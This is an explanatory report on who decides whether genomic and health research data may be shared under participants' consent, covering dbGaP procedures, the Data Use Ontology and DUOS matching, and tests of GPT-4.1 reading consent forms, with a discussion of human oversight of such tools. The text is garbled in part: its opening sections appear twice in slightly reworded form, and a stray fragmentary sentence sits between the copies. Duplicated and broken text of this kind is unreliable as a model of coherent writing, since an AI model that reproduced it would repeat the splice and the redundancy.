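# How far AI can decide on research data sharing and consent, and what human oversight it needs

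## Who decides whether research data may be shared, and on what grounds?

Research data sharing means making the data from one study available to researchers who did not collect them. When the data describe people, especially their genes and health, someone first has to judge whether the new use fits what the participants agreed to, protects their privacy, respects their communities, and complies with contracts and the law. Committees, university officials and government staff have traditionally done this by reading documents. Software now does parts of the work, and language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read the same consent forms and contracts. Different people make these judgements at different times, and how much AI can take over depends on what each judgement involves.

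The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), for example, shares genetic and health data from the studies it funds, and from some others, through dbGaP, the database of Genotypes and Phenotypes. NIH distinguishes three types of access: open, where anyone may download the data; registered, where users must sign up; and controlled, where someone reviews each request before releasing any data. The most sensitive data in dbGaP are under controlled access and go only to approved users for approved purposes.

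### From the consent form to the repository

In an imaginary NIH-funded study of melanoma, a skin cancer, 3,000 patients give blood so that researchers can sequence their genomes. The research team writes the consent form. Before the study starts, an ethics board that reviews research on people (in the United States, an institutional review board) must approve the form and the rest of the plan. Each patient then decides whether to sign.

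NIH treats that signed consent as the basis for deciding how the data may be shared. Under specific consent, a patient agrees to a named study or field, such as research on melanoma. Broad consent covers a range of unspecified future research. Repositories have reasons to prefer broad consent. Dahlquist, Nelson and Fullerton (2023), in *Cloud-based biomedical data storage and analysis for genomic research*, compared the 2021 policies of dbGaP and five NIH cloud platforms and found that one platform, Kids First, gave low priority to data whose donors had consented only to research on a particular disease.

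Once the sequencing is done, the team's institution decides whether the patients' data may be deposited in dbGaP. According to NIH's *Supporting Statement A* (2026), a filing to the White House budget office, an official of the institution certifies that the deposit complies with the law and the institution's own policies, that participants' identities will not be disclosed to dbGaP, and that an ethics board, privacy board or similar body has reviewed the plan. The certificate also lists the conditions on reuse, called data use limitations, which NIH staff then enter into dbGaP.

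Before any outsider asks for the data, the institution reduces the patients' consent form to a few limitations, and NIH staff enter those limitations into a database. Whoever later reviews a request works mainly from the database entry, so mistakes made in either step carry over into the review. NIH has recorded violations in which someone set up a study incorrectly in dbGaP and the system sent users the wrong data.

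### The access request

Now a researcher at another university wants the melanoma data to study a different skin cancer. According to NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP*, the applicant must be a permanent employee of roughly professorial rank or a senior researcher; graduate students and postdocs cannot apply themselves. The applicant describes the project in a paragraph or two and submits an access request, which a signing official at the applicant's own university must sign before it goes to NIH. A university can also block access for reasons unrelated to the project. Wake Forest CTSI's *Important Update on NIH Data Access and Security Compliance* (2025) told its researchers that the university had paused all access to dbGaP in October 2025 because its computing environment did not yet meet new NIH security standards, which include 110 controls.

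Once the request is signed, it goes to a data access committee, which decides whether a researcher may use a restricted dataset. At NIH, the committee's members are federal employees. *Leveraging Algorithms to Improve Decision-Making Workflows for Genomic Data Access and Management* (Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues, 2022) reduces the job of such committees to three checks: whether the proposed use is permitted, whether the researcher is qualified and allowed to have the data, and whether the project has the required ethics and regulatory approvals. An NIH committee can approve the request, reject it or send it back for revision. It may also ask for more information if it fears that the findings could harm a group, for instance by stigmatising it.

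A fair amount of the committee's work is checking forms. Of the most common reasons NIH lists for rejecting applications, only one is a mismatch between the project and the data use limitations. The others are an ethics board letter that does not meet the requirements and personnel errors, such as applicants naming themselves as their own signing official.

Not every repository has a committee of this sort. At Genomics England, which holds genomes from British patients, an independent committee that includes participants decides who gets access. The *Dyslexia Data Consortium*, a small repository of brain scans, has project staff decide on requests. In 2021 the *All of Us* programme, NIH's large national health study, had no committee reviewing individual projects. Instead, according to Dahlquist and colleagues, it vetted each user once and issued a "data passport".

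### After approval

Once a request is approved, a data use agreement binds the researcher and the institution receiving the data. Under NIH's agreement, users may use the data only for the approved project. They may not try to identify or contact participants, sell the data, or share the data with anyone outside the approved request. They must report a breach within 24 hours. Access lasts a year. The researcher must then either renew it or destroy all copies, except that the institution may keep an encrypted copy of the minimum needed to support published results. NIH can end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

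It is harder to establish whether users keep these promises. By July 2018, NIH had approved 42,292 requests and identified 38 violations, or about 0.1%, according to its *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations*. The true number may be higher, because the agreement relies on users to report their own breaches and the count includes only those that came to light. The US Government Accountability Office has since recommended that NIH monitor compliance "proactively and comprehensively", which NIH (2025) cites among its reasons for a draft policy on controlled-access data.

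The other approach is to keep the data in a secure research environment, where researchers analyse it without receiving copies and the platform's operator can check whatever leaves. At Genomics England, when a researcher wants to take out results for a publication, an "Airlock" team assesses whether the results could identify a participant and whether the export fits the project as originally proposed. This check adds a decision that the download model lacks, at the point when the privacy risk is easiest to see.

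Requiring researchers to analyse data on a controlled platform does not protect copies they downloaded earlier. UK Biobank, a large British health study, told researchers in 2024 to do their analyses only on its platform. Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* reports that a significant number of research groups still held copies from before the change, and that the recommendations UK Biobank accepted in 2026 still included automatic blocks on downloading individual participants' data.

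### Five kinds of restriction

The grounds for refusing a request or attaching conditions to it come from five sources, and meeting the requirements of one does not meet those of the others.

- Consent: if the melanoma patients agreed only to melanoma research, a diabetes researcher cannot have their data, however good the project.
- Privacy: a user with full approval still may not generate facial images from the data if the images could show who the participants are.
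- Community authority: NIH's agreement makes users responsible for complying with Tribal law, so a Native American nation whose law requires its own approval for research on its members can stop a project that every signed form allows.
- Contracts and ownership: a researcher who changes universities cannot take the data along. The old project has to close, and the new university has to sign its own agreement and win a fresh approval.
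- National law: US rules restrict the flow of Americans' sensitive data to "countries of concern", and since April 2025 NIH has barred institutions located there from its controlled-access data, as NIH (2025) recounts in its security standards for repositories.

### Why automate any of this?

The usual argument for automating review is the volume of requests. *Empirical validation of an automated approach to data use oversight* (2021) reports an exponential rise in dbGaP requests since 2006 and concludes that manual review cannot keep up. Terra's *Ontology and automation* adds that many committees outside NIH consist of faculty members who review requests on top of a full-time job. The growth in requests was real, but both sources come from developers of software for automating review, which is a reason for some care.

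More recent figures make it less clear that requests to dbGaP keep rising. NIH's 2026 filing reports about 4,430 requests a year, averaged over two years, from 1,123 lead researchers. The 42,292 approvals up to mid-2018 average roughly 3,800 a year over eleven years, and if requests were climbing steeply all that time, the last of those years must have been well above the average. The filing also reports fewer applicants than the previous one did, and four requests per applicant, down from ten. Some of that drop may reflect a different way of counting. Still, anyone who justifies automation by rising demand needs newer numbers than those now cited.

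Inconsistency seems to me the better argument for software, if one may put it in terms of a single phrase.

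## Who decides whether research data may be shared, and on what grounds?

Research data sharing means making a study's data available to researchers who did not collect them. When the data describe people, especially their genes and health, someone must first judge whether the new use fits what the participants agreed to, protects their privacy, respects their communities, and complies with contracts and the law. Committees, university officials and government staff have traditionally done this by reading documents. Software now does parts of the work, and language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read the same consent forms and contracts. In practice, different people make several judgements at different times, and how much AI can take over depends on what those judgements involve.

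The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), for example, shares genetic and health data from the studies it funds, and from some others, through dbGaP, the database of Genotypes and Phenotypes. NIH distinguishes three types of access: open, where anyone may download the data; registered, where users must sign up; and controlled, where someone reviews each request before releasing any data. Data on individual participants in dbGaP are under controlled access, so they go only to approved users for approved purposes.

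### From the consent form to the repository

In an imaginary NIH-funded study of melanoma, a skin cancer, 3,000 patients give blood so that researchers can sequence their genomes. The research team writes the consent form. An ethics board that reviews research on people (in the United States, an institutional review board) must approve the form and the rest of the plan before the study starts. Each patient then decides whether to sign.

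NIH bases decisions about how to share data on the consent the patient originally signed. A patient may agree to a named study or field, such as melanoma research (specific consent), or to a range of future research not yet specified (broad consent). Repositories may prefer broad consent. *Cloud-based biomedical data storage and analysis for genomic research* (Dahlquist, Nelson and Fullerton, 2023) compared the 2021 policies of dbGaP and five NIH cloud platforms and found that one of the platforms, Kids First, gave low priority to data whose donors had consented only to research on a particular disease.

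When the team has finished sequencing, the decision passes to its institution. According to NIH's *Supporting Statement A* (2026), a filing to the White House budget office, an official of the institution certifies that the deposit complies with the law and the institution's own policies, that dbGaP will not receive participants' identities, and that an ethics board, privacy board or similar body has reviewed the plan. The certificate also lists the data use limitations, or conditions on reuse, which NIH staff then enter into dbGaP.

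Before any outsider asks for the data, the institution reduces the patients' consent form to a few limitations, and NIH staff enter these into a database. Whoever later reviews a request works mainly from the database entry, including any mistakes made in either step. NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations* lists cases in which users received the wrong data because of an error in a study's dbGaP settings.

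### The access request

Now a researcher at another university wants the melanoma data to study a different skin cancer. According to NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP*, the applicant must be a permanent employee who is either a senior researcher or of roughly the same rank as a professor; graduate students and postdocs cannot apply themselves. The applicant describes the project in a paragraph or two and submits an access request, which a signing official at the applicant's own university must sign before it goes to an NIH committee. The university can also block access for reasons unrelated to the project. In October 2025, Wake Forest University paused access to dbGaP because its computing environment did not yet meet new NIH security standards, which include 110 controls, according to Wake Forest CTSI's *Important Update on NIH Data Access and Security Compliance* (2025).

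Once the request is signed, it goes to a data access committee, which decides whether a researcher may use a restricted dataset. At NIH, the committee's members are federal employees. In *Leveraging Algorithms to Improve Decision-Making Workflows for Genomic Data Access and Management*, Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022) reduce the job of such committees to three checks: whether the proposed use is permitted, whether the researcher is qualified and allowed to have the data, and whether the project has the required ethics and regulatory approvals. An NIH committee can approve the request, reject it or send it back for revision. It may also ask for more information if it fears that the research could stigmatise or otherwise harm a group.

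A fair amount of the committee's work is checking forms. NIH lists the most common reasons for rejection as a mismatch between the project and the data use limitations, an ethics board letter that does not meet the requirements, and personnel errors, such as applicants naming themselves as their own signing official.

Not every repository has a committee of this sort. At Genomics England, which holds genomes from British patients, an independent committee that includes participants decides on access. The *Dyslexia Data Consortium*, a repository of brain scans, leaves access requests to project staff. In 2021 *All of Us*, NIH's large national health study, had no such committee. Dahlquist and colleagues report that it used a "data passport" to approve users rather than projects.

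### After approval

Once a request is approved, a data use agreement binds the researcher and the institution receiving the data. Under NIH's version, they may use the data only for the approved project. They may not try to identify or contact participants, sell the data, or share them with anyone the approved request doesn't cover. They must report a breach within 24 hours. Access lasts a year, after which the researcher must either renew it or destroy the copies. The institution may keep an encrypted copy of the minimum data needed to support its published results. NIH can end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

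It is harder to establish whether users keep these promises. By July 2018 NIH had approved 42,292 requests and identified 38 violations, or about 0.1%, but the agreement relies on users to report their own breaches, and the count leaves out any violations that went undetected. The US Government Accountability Office has since recommended that NIH monitor compliance "proactively and comprehensively", and NIH (2025) cites this recommendation among the reasons for a draft policy on controlled-access data.

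The other approach is to keep the data in a secure research environment, where researchers analyse it without receiving a copy and the platform's operator can check whatever leaves. When a researcher at Genomics England wants to take out results for a publication, an "Airlock" team assesses whether they could reveal who a participant is and whether the export fits the project as originally proposed. In the download model, no one makes an equivalent decision after access is granted.

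A secure environment does not protect data that researchers have already downloaded. In 2024, UK Biobank, a large British health study, told researchers to analyse its data only on its platform. Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* reports that a significant number of research groups still held copies from before the change, and that the recommendations UK Biobank accepted in 2026 still included automatic blocks on downloading individual participants' data.

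### Five kinds of restriction

The grounds for refusing a request or attaching conditions to it come from five sources, and satisfying one does not satisfy the others.

- Consent: if the melanoma patients agreed only to melanoma research, a diabetes researcher cannot have their data, however good the project.
- Privacy: a user with full approval still may not generate facial images from the data if the images could show who the participants are.
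- Community authority: NIH's agreement makes users responsible for complying with Tribal law, so a Native American nation whose law requires its own approval for research on its members could stop a project that every signed form allows.
- Contracts and ownership: a researcher who changes universities cannot take the data along. The old project has to close, and the new university has to sign its own agreement and win a fresh approval.
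- National law: US rules restrict the flow of Americans' sensitive data to "countries of concern", and in April 2025 NIH barred institutions located there from its controlled-access data, as NIH (2025) recounts in its security standards for repositories.

### Why automate any of this?

The usual argument for automating review is the volume of requests. *Empirical validation of an automated approach to data use oversight* (2021) reports an exponential rise in dbGaP requests since 2006 and concludes that manual review cannot keep up. Terra's *Ontology and automation* adds that many committees at research institutions consist of faculty members who review requests on top of a full-time job. Both sources come from developers of software for automating review, so their claims warrant some caution.

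More recent figures make it less clear that requests to dbGaP are still rising. In its 2026 filing, NIH reports about 4,430 requests a year, averaged over two years, from 1,123 lead researchers. The 42,292 approvals up to mid-2018 average roughly 3,800 a year over eleven years, and if requests were climbing steeply throughout that period, the last of those years must have been well above the average. NIH also reports fewer applicants than in its previous filing, and four requests per applicant instead of ten, though some of that drop may reflect a different way of counting. Anyone who justifies automation by a continuing rise in requests to dbGaP needs newer numbers than the ones in circulation.

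Inconsistency is probably the better argument. In *The Data Use Ontology to streamline responsible access to human biomedical datasets*, Lawson, Cabili and colleagues (2021) describe how committees have differed in reading a ban on "commercial use" in consent forms. Some take it to exclude companies, while others take it to exclude commercial purposes, whoever pursues them. Suppose a drug company's scientist wants to do basic biology with no product in view, while a university lab wants to develop a diagnostic test and license it. A committee using the first reading would reject the company scientist and approve the university lab, and a committee using the second would do the reverse. Permission to study a disease "and related conditions" is similarly ambiguous, and our skin cancer researcher would face this problem. Readings also change over the years, so data can be used in ways the participants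 never agreed to.

Outsiders can rarely check any of this, since most committees do not publish their decisions and, as Rahimzadeh and colleagues point out, no common procedural standards govern their work. Software that gives the same answer to the same request, and keeps a record of it, would be an improvement. Committee members surveyed in *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data* named record-keeping more often than any other benefit. But somebody has to choose a reading of "commercial use" before a program can apply it consistently, and if that reading is wrong, the program will repeat the error every time it applies it.

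### Kinds of tool, and kinds of oversight

The simplest tools use rule-based matching. Someone translates the limits on a dataset's use into standard codes, such as those of the Data Use Ontology (DUO), and the researcher describes the project in the same codes. The program then compares the two using if-then rules that people wrote, so anyone can trace how it reached its answer.

A language model can answer a question about a consent form directly from the form's text, without anyone coding the form first. This avoids a lot of work with old forms in idiosyncratic wording. However, nobody writes out the model's steps in advance either, and its explanation of an answer may not match how it reached that answer.

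An agent is a language model that can use other software to act on its conclusions, for example by looking up the agreement, writing to the applicant or opening the account. An agent's mistake may therefore release data before a person can step in, while a mistake by a matching program or a model that only reads is just bad advice until a person follows it.

People can oversee any of these tools in three ways, all of which already exist for human users of data. They can approve each decision before it takes effect, as NIH's committees do. They can monitor the system while it runs, with the power to intervene. AnVIL, one of the NIH platforms that Dahlquist and colleagues examined, logs what users do, checks for abnormal activity and can suspend access. Or they can audit afterwards, as *All of Us* does when a review board looks into a study, which any member of the public can request. Later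 audit costs the least and suits mistakes that can still be corrected, such as a wrongful refusal, after which the researcher can apply again with some delay. It is less suited to wrongful releases, because a copy that has left the repository may stay out for years.

How far to trust a tool with a given step therefore depends on whether it can find the rule, whether it can apply it, and whether it has the authority to decide. For the skin cancer request, the tool would have to find everything that bears on the data, including the limitations in dbGaP, the terms of the agreement, and perhaps a Tribal law that neither of them quotes. It would then have to judge whether this cancer counts as a condition "related" to melanoma. Even if it got both right, its answer would only be a recommendation, because at dbGaP a committee of federal employees makes the decision. Where the wording supports two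 readings, as "commercial use" does, choosing one amounts to making a rule, which also requires authority.

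## Can software match a research request to the uses participants agreed to?

Rule-based matching needs one set of codes for both datasets and requests. For genetic and health data, the usual set is the Data Use Ontology (DUO). An ontology is a list of defined terms that records how they relate to each other. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), an international standards body, approved DUO in January 2019. Each DUO code's meaning is permanent, so a committee reading a dataset's entry in 2040 should find the same limits as one reading it today.

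### How the codes work

DUO has two kinds of terms. Permission terms state the broadest use that participants allowed: use without restriction, any research, health research, research on a named disease, or research on ancestry. Modifiers add conditions, such as requiring users to collaborate with the original team or limiting them to genetic studies. DUO does not list diseases itself, so whoever codes a dataset for research on one disease takes the disease from a separate catalogue, now usually Mondo, which groups specific diseases under more general ones.

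This ordering lets a program draw conclusions that nobody typed in. Research on a particular disease is a kind of health research, and health research is a kind of general research. A melanoma study therefore fits a dataset open to all health research, even if "melanoma" appears nowhere in the dataset's entry. It also fits a dataset limited to cancer, because melanoma is a kind of cancer. The inference works only from specific to general, so a request to do general health research does not fit a dataset limited to melanoma. If the purpose fits, the program still has to check the modifiers and refuse the request if it fails any of them.

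Lawson and colleagues (2021) counted 25 terms in the standard, while Lawson, Ghanaim and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning NIH’s existing data use restrictions to the GA4GH DUO standard*, counted 18 (five permissions and 13 modifiers). The two teams seem to have counted the same list differently, since two online catalogues, Ontobee's *Data Use Ontology* and BioPortal's *The Data Use Ontology* (2021), both list the release of 23 February 2021, which is the one the 2021 paper describes.

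Either way, the list is short by design. Its developers argue that a vocabulary covering every possible combination of conditions would never stop growing.

### Four requests for the melanoma data

Suppose the patients in our imaginary melanoma study agreed only to melanoma research by non-profit organisations. The dataset would carry the code for research on one disease, the catalogue's code for melanoma, and a modifier for non-profit users. DUO has separate modifiers for non-profit organisations, for non-commercial purposes and for the two combined, so the person coding the dataset has to decide which one fits the consent form. Four researchers then apply to use the data.

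| Request | Purpose | User | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A university lab wants to study acral melanoma, which grows on the palms and soles | Fits, as a kind of melanoma | Fits | Approve |
| A drug company wants to study melanoma | Fits | Does not fit | Refuse |
| A university lab wants to study basal cell carcinoma, another skin cancer | Does not fit | Fits | Refuse |
| A university lab wants to study why some people tan and others burn, which affects their risk of melanoma | No exact code | Fits | Depends on the code someone picks |

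The third applicant is the skin cancer researcher from the previous section. Refusing the request is correct under this consent form. If the form had allowed research on "melanoma and related conditions", someone would first have had to list the related conditions, because DUO has no code for "related".

The fourth request is hard to code because tanning is a trait, and a catalogue of diseases has no place for it. The program approves the project if it is coded as melanoma research but refuses it if it is coded as health research. A committee could read the project description and ask whether the lab really aims to understand melanoma. The program leaves that judgement to whoever chooses the code, who may well be the person who wants the data.

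### What the tests found

The Broad Institute, a genomics research centre in Massachusetts, built the Data Use Oversight System (DUOS) to compare real research requests with the uses participants agreed to. The data access committee receives the algorithm's answer as a suggestion, and its members can also check whether the coding was right.

The first published test used some of the Broad's own datasets. In *Empirical validation of an automated approach to data use oversight*, Cabili, Lawson and colleagues could express 118 of 123 data use limitations (96%) and all 52 research proposals in DUO terms. The algorithm reached the same decision as the committee in every case they compared. Rahimzadeh and colleagues put the number of cases at 51, apparently referring to the same test.

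That is a good result, but the sample is small. Even if the 51 requests were typical, agreement on all of them is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true disagreement rate of nearly 6%. At dbGaP's current volume of requests, that rate would mean about 250 disagreements a year.

How much the agreement shows also depends on how many requests the committee refused. If the committee approved 49 of the 51 requests, a program that approved everything would have agreed with it 96% of the time without checking any codes. Neither the abstract by Cabili and colleagues nor the account by Rahimzadeh and colleagues gives the number of refusals. Without that number, perfect agreement is weak evidence that the algorithm catches requests that should be refused.

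Later statements make weaker claims. Australian BioCommons' *Data Access Committee Management*, a guide for research institutions, puts agreement in testing at over 90% but cites no source. In an undated blog post, *Expediting scientific discovery by streamlining data access with DUOS*, Lawson wrote that the team was working to bring the algorithm's decisions closer to the committee's, which implies that agreement was not yet perfect.

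The study by Lawson and colleagues (2023) was much larger, but it tested only the coding. They translated 3,575 data use limitations from dbGaP into DUO terms by hand, succeeding with 91% at the first attempt. About 5% were unclear, and the total rose to 93% after five experts, mostly chairs of NIH committees, reviewed those. Another 3% fitted in part. For instance, "brain health and disease" has no full equivalent because Mondo has a code for brain disease but none for brain health.

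The remaining 112 limitations, also about 3%, did not fit at all, and most of them named something other than a single disease. Forty-one referred to an area of research, such as ageing, smoking or the human microbiome. Forty named a mixed set of disorders that the catalogue does not group together, such as eye movement disorders or addictive disorders. Another 16 named a clinical condition or a bodily trait, such as platelet function or breast density on a mammogram. The mismatches therefore came mostly from the disease catalogue, while DUO's own permissions and modifiers worked well.

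The share of limitations that could be put into DUO terms also varied between committees. It was 98% of 1,227 at the National Cancer Institute and 87% of 467 at the National Human Genome Research Institute. Committees with few datasets tended to have the lowest rates, and their consent forms often restrict research to a particular part of the body or an unusual category of disease.

I would not expect 93% in every repository. NIH offers institutions a set of standard limitations, and DUO's developers drew on dbGaP's existing vocabulary, so DUO was already suited to these data. Lawson and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that they tested no other repository. They also started with the limitation as dbGaP records it, so if an institution had made a mistake, translating it faithfully would still count as a success.

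### How much agreement with a committee proves

People did the coding in both studies, so neither shows how well software would handle an ordinary consent form. Language models may be able to take over the coding, though they would make errors of their own. Coding also requires some of the judgement that automation was supposed to spare people, since NIH's committee chairs have to settle one limitation in twenty.

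The algorithm also relies on how the applicant codes the request. If an applicant codes a project as melanoma research, the algorithm gives the answer for melanoma research, whatever the lab does with the data afterwards. A committee member who reads the full description may notice that the planned analysis has little to do with melanoma. This is a good reason to keep the description. NIH's *Controlled-Access Data Repository Guidebook* (2025) requires one in every request, covering the objectives, study design, analysis plan and fit with the dataset's limitations.

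Committee decisions are also an imperfect benchmark. Committees disagree about phrases such as "commercial use", so an algorithm cannot match all of them. Lawson contends that when terms are unclear, committees tend to withhold data they could have shared, because they fear liability. If that is right, an algorithm tuned to match committees will also withhold too much.

The people involved also overlap. Lawson has been product manager for DUOS, vice chair of the Broad's data access committee and co-lead of the GA4GH group responsible for DUO. I know of no sign that this distorted the results, but the Broad's committee has used DUOS since early 2018, so its decisions are not an independent standard for judging the software. A more convincing test would give the original consent forms and requests to several committees that had not seen the algorithm's answers, and include many requests that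 should be refused.

### Starting with the least restricted data

Lawson and colleagues (2023) believe DUOS could automate the whole access process, but they report that some people in the field have urged caution. The team plans to start with datasets open to general research and move gradually to more restrictive ones. About 1,400 of the dbGaP limitations, or roughly two in five, allow general research.

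This order makes sense as a way to limit errors. When participants have allowed any kind of research, a program can hardly approve the wrong purpose, though it can still miss a modifier. But for the same reason, automation saves the committee little thought on these requests. The committee still has to check the applicant and the paperwork, and consider whether the project could harm a group of people. Rahimzadeh and colleagues include potential harm to communities among the matters that people need to deliberate on, and a dataset open to all research has no limitation that would stop such a project.

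The plan would therefore test, with fairly little risk, whether the system works in daily use. It would provide less evidence of how well the algorithm handles narrow consent, where committees most need help. Good results on general-research data would not by themselves justify moving on to the melanoma dataset.

### Writing the codes into the consent form

The developers' best reply to the complaint about hand coding is that future studies can avoid it. In July 2020 GA4GH approved its Machine-Readable Consent Guidance, which offers standard clauses for consent forms, each already matched to a DUO term. If the melanoma team had used these clauses, the same codes would have appeared in its data-sharing plan, the institution's certificate and the repository's entry, and nobody would have had to translate the patients' consent forms into codes.

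This would remove a source of error. It would also address an ethical worry that Lawson and colleagues (2023) raise about coding old forms, that someone reinterprets the participants' consent after they have signed. That worry remains for existing datasets, and it is unclear who should make the final decision about their codes. The institution that deposited the data chose the original limitation, so ideally it would confirm the code too. Lawson and colleagues suggest that NIH could reuse a procedure it once applied to summary results from genetic studies. NIH asked institutions whether their results were sensitive, and treated those that did not reply in time as having no objection to open sharing. This is practical when a repository holds thousands of old datasets, but if NIH treated silence as agreement to a DUO code, nobody who knew the study would have checked the code against the consent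 form.

Standard clauses code the permitted uses of a dataset, but the applicant still has to code the request, so the tanning study would be just as hard to classify. The clauses also encourage research teams to offer participants the choices that a computer can process. A patient who would allow research only on melanoma and skin ageing may find no clause that fits. Organisations can add their own conditions (Lawson et al., 2021), but a person has to check any that fall outside DUO.

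### Proposals for extending DUO

Anyone can propose a new DUO term through a public website if a real use case supports it. But Lawson and colleagues (2023) reported no plans to add terms for the 112 limitations that did not fit. Many of these came from consent forms written before broad sharing was common, some contained logical contradictions, and few people were asking for them. Leaving them out is reasonable for a standard that has to stay usable, though it means committees will keep handling such datasets by hand.

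Some rare disease groups have objected that the list is too short to represent their conditions. Lawson and colleagues (2021) call this a red herring, since researchers may study any rare disease with data open to general or health research. They add that RARE-X, a rare disease organisation, came to support DUO after talking to its developers. Their reply works for families who want as much research as possible, but it does not help participants who want to limit their data to their own disease. Those participants need a specific code, and if the catalogue of diseases lacks one, choosing a broader term would release their data for research they did not agree to.

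Other formats can express more than DUO. DUO grew out of 19 "Consent Codes" published in 2016. *Getting your DUCs in a row* (2024), which sets out a separate format called Digital Use Conditions, criticises those codes because users could not vary, elaborate or reverse the meaning of a term. Two other formats, the Automatable Discovery and Access Matrix and LegalRuleML, label each rule as a permission, a prohibition or a condition. With such a format, the melanoma team could permit research on melanoma and on traits that affect its risk, and forbid everything else.

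A richer format would make the rules harder to write. Lawson and colleagues (2021) warn that people would have to translate their intuitions into formal logic, which invites confusion and mistakes. The worry is plausible, though they have their own standard to defend. In DUO, "not-for-profit use only" is a single term. In a richer format, someone might have to define "profit" and then state whether it is allowed, forbidden or restricted, and a slip could reverse the rule. More expressive codes would cover more of the difficult 7%, but would probably cause more errors in the easy 93%.

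Lawson and colleagues (2021) instead propose keeping the codes and changing what committees approve. They would combine DUO with GA4GH's Passport standard, a machine-readable record of a researcher's access permissions. A committee would approve a researcher for a type of use, such as non-profit cancer research, and the researcher would then automatically get access to every dataset that allows it, including datasets added later. This would save many repeat applications. It would also make coding errors more serious, because a new dataset with the wrong code would immediately become available to everyone already approved for that type of use.

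### From the NIH pilot to 2026

By February 2021, custodians had attached DUO terms to more than 200,000 datasets worldwide, but 203,900 of these belonged to a Japanese biobank network that counts every sample as a dataset. The other organisations listed had about 2,500 between them. Researchers were slow to adopt the search tools. Only 2.6% of those who applied for cancer data from the Sanger Institute, a British genomics centre, between April and October 2020 had used the DUO search to find datasets that fitted their purpose.

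DUOS moved from the Broad to NIH in stages. According to *Next Generation Data Access Models* (Lawson, 2020), two NIH committees tried it in 2019 and four more in 2020, and the Broad's own committee received over 200 requests through the system in 2020. An official NIH pilot with up to six committees was due in 2021. By December 2023, the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) was describing the pilot as a test by four committees "to various extents". NHGRI's summary stresses that NIH committees keep oversight, but it doesn't include how often the algorithm's suggestions matched the committees' decisions. A published comparison of the two would be more informative than the 51 cases from the Broad, because NIH's committees did not build the system.

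For one group of Australian genomics institutions, control over the data and the paperwork mattered more than an automatic comparison of codes. Carnuccio, Cowley and colleagues (2023) compared several systems for these institutions in *Data Access Committee Management Systems*. They called the DUOS matching algorithm "sophisticated" but chose a Finnish program, the Resource Entitlement Management System. DUOS ran on servers in the United States, used an access agreement written under American law, and was designed for one committee per organisation. The team's developers also tried to run their own copy of DUOS but failed.

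Where repositories use DUOS, much of the time it saves comes from simpler functions. Under its "Library Card" scheme, a university's signing official authorises a researcher once, and the researcher can then send requests to committees without a new signature. One application can also cover data from several sources.

The algorithm's role has stayed smaller than its developers first hoped. In an early post, Terra, the Broad's platform for analysing data, discussed automating the access decision "entirely". In the feature described in Terra's *Streamlining Data Access*, however, a committee approves the request and DUOS then updates the researcher's permissions automatically.

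Since November 2025, NIH has required repositories covered by its new standards to use NIH committees to approve or disapprove requests. NIH's *Mini Supporting Statement A* (2026) describes the plan for SCHARE, an NIH repository that expects about 100 requests a year. SCHARE's committee will operate through DUOS, as AnVIL's already does, and may use the matching algorithm to "advise their decision". Under these rules, a committee's approval is needed even for requests for data open to any research, the category that Lawson and colleagues wanted to automate first.

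## How accurately do language models read consent forms?

A language model can answer questions about a consent form without using DUO codes. The largest published test of this is *Large Language Model–Assisted Review of Clinical Trial Informed Consent for Data Reuse* (Amugongo, Schaller and colleagues, 2026), from the German drug company Boehringer Ingelheim. It tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 926 consent forms from clinical trials. On the last 488 forms, the model agreed with the company's experts on about nine answers in ten. However, it missed the extra restrictions on reuse in 98 of the 108 forms where the experts had found them.

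Drug companies face much the same task as the institutions that deposit data in dbGaP. A trial run in several countries has a consent form for each country, often in more than one version, and someone has to determine what each version allows before the company can reuse the data. At Boehringer, a reviewer took about seven minutes per form on average.

### From a form to 21 answers

The forms in the test were unsigned templates and national versions, typically at least 15 pages long. The tool splits a form into passages of up to 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). For each question, it searches once for passages that share keywords with the question and once for passages with a similar meaning. Each search returns five passages. Since the two sets can overlap, the model receives between five and ten passages, along with the question and instructions that the experts wrote.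 The model then returns an answer, a supporting quotation and a short explanation. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, is meant to make a model base its answers on the document and make up less.

The model answers the same 21 questions about every form. Four are about who may receive the data, for instance independent researchers. Twelve are about purposes, from studying the trial drug to developing any kind of treatment. Three cover how long the company keeps the data or the link to the patient's identity. The last two are about whether the form mentions genetic information and whether it contains any other restriction on reuse. For recipients and purposes, the model can answer yes, no or "not applicable", which means the form does not mention the use. For the other five questions, it can answer only yes or no.

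Suppose the form in our imaginary melanoma study allows researchers to use the data "to better understand your disease and related health problems". The right answers would be yes for research on melanoma, yes for research on related diseases and "not mentioned" for developing diagnostic tests. The tool would not settle whether another skin cancer counts as related.

The model's instructions include some judgements about what consent wording means. Under one of them, a promise not to use the data in "another clinical trial" does not limit reuse. Boehringer's experts may be right, but a patient could easily read the promise more broadly. Accuracy in this study therefore means agreement with the company's reading of its forms.

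### Nine answers in ten, four forms in ten

On the first 438 forms, the model got 81.6% of the answers right. The team then tested it on 488 other forms and revised the instructions three times during this test. Accuracy over all 488 was 89.6%, with 1,071 wrong answers out of 10,248.

Only 186 of the 488 forms (38.1%) had all 21 answers right, although 89.6% of individual answers were right. If each answer had an independent 89.6% chance of being right, only about 10% of forms (0.896 to the power of 21), or about 49, would have had no errors. Errors must therefore have clustered in certain forms. The 302 forms with at least one error had an average of 3.5 wrong answers each.

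One likely reason is that the questions overlap. Several cover the trial disease, related diseases, diseases in the same branch of medicine and all diseases, so a model that misreads one sentence can get several answers wrong. Forms from the same country also tend to share wording. The model got every answer right in 32 of 39 Polish forms and all ten Norwegian ones, but in only six of 51 Korean forms and one of 15 Japanese ones.

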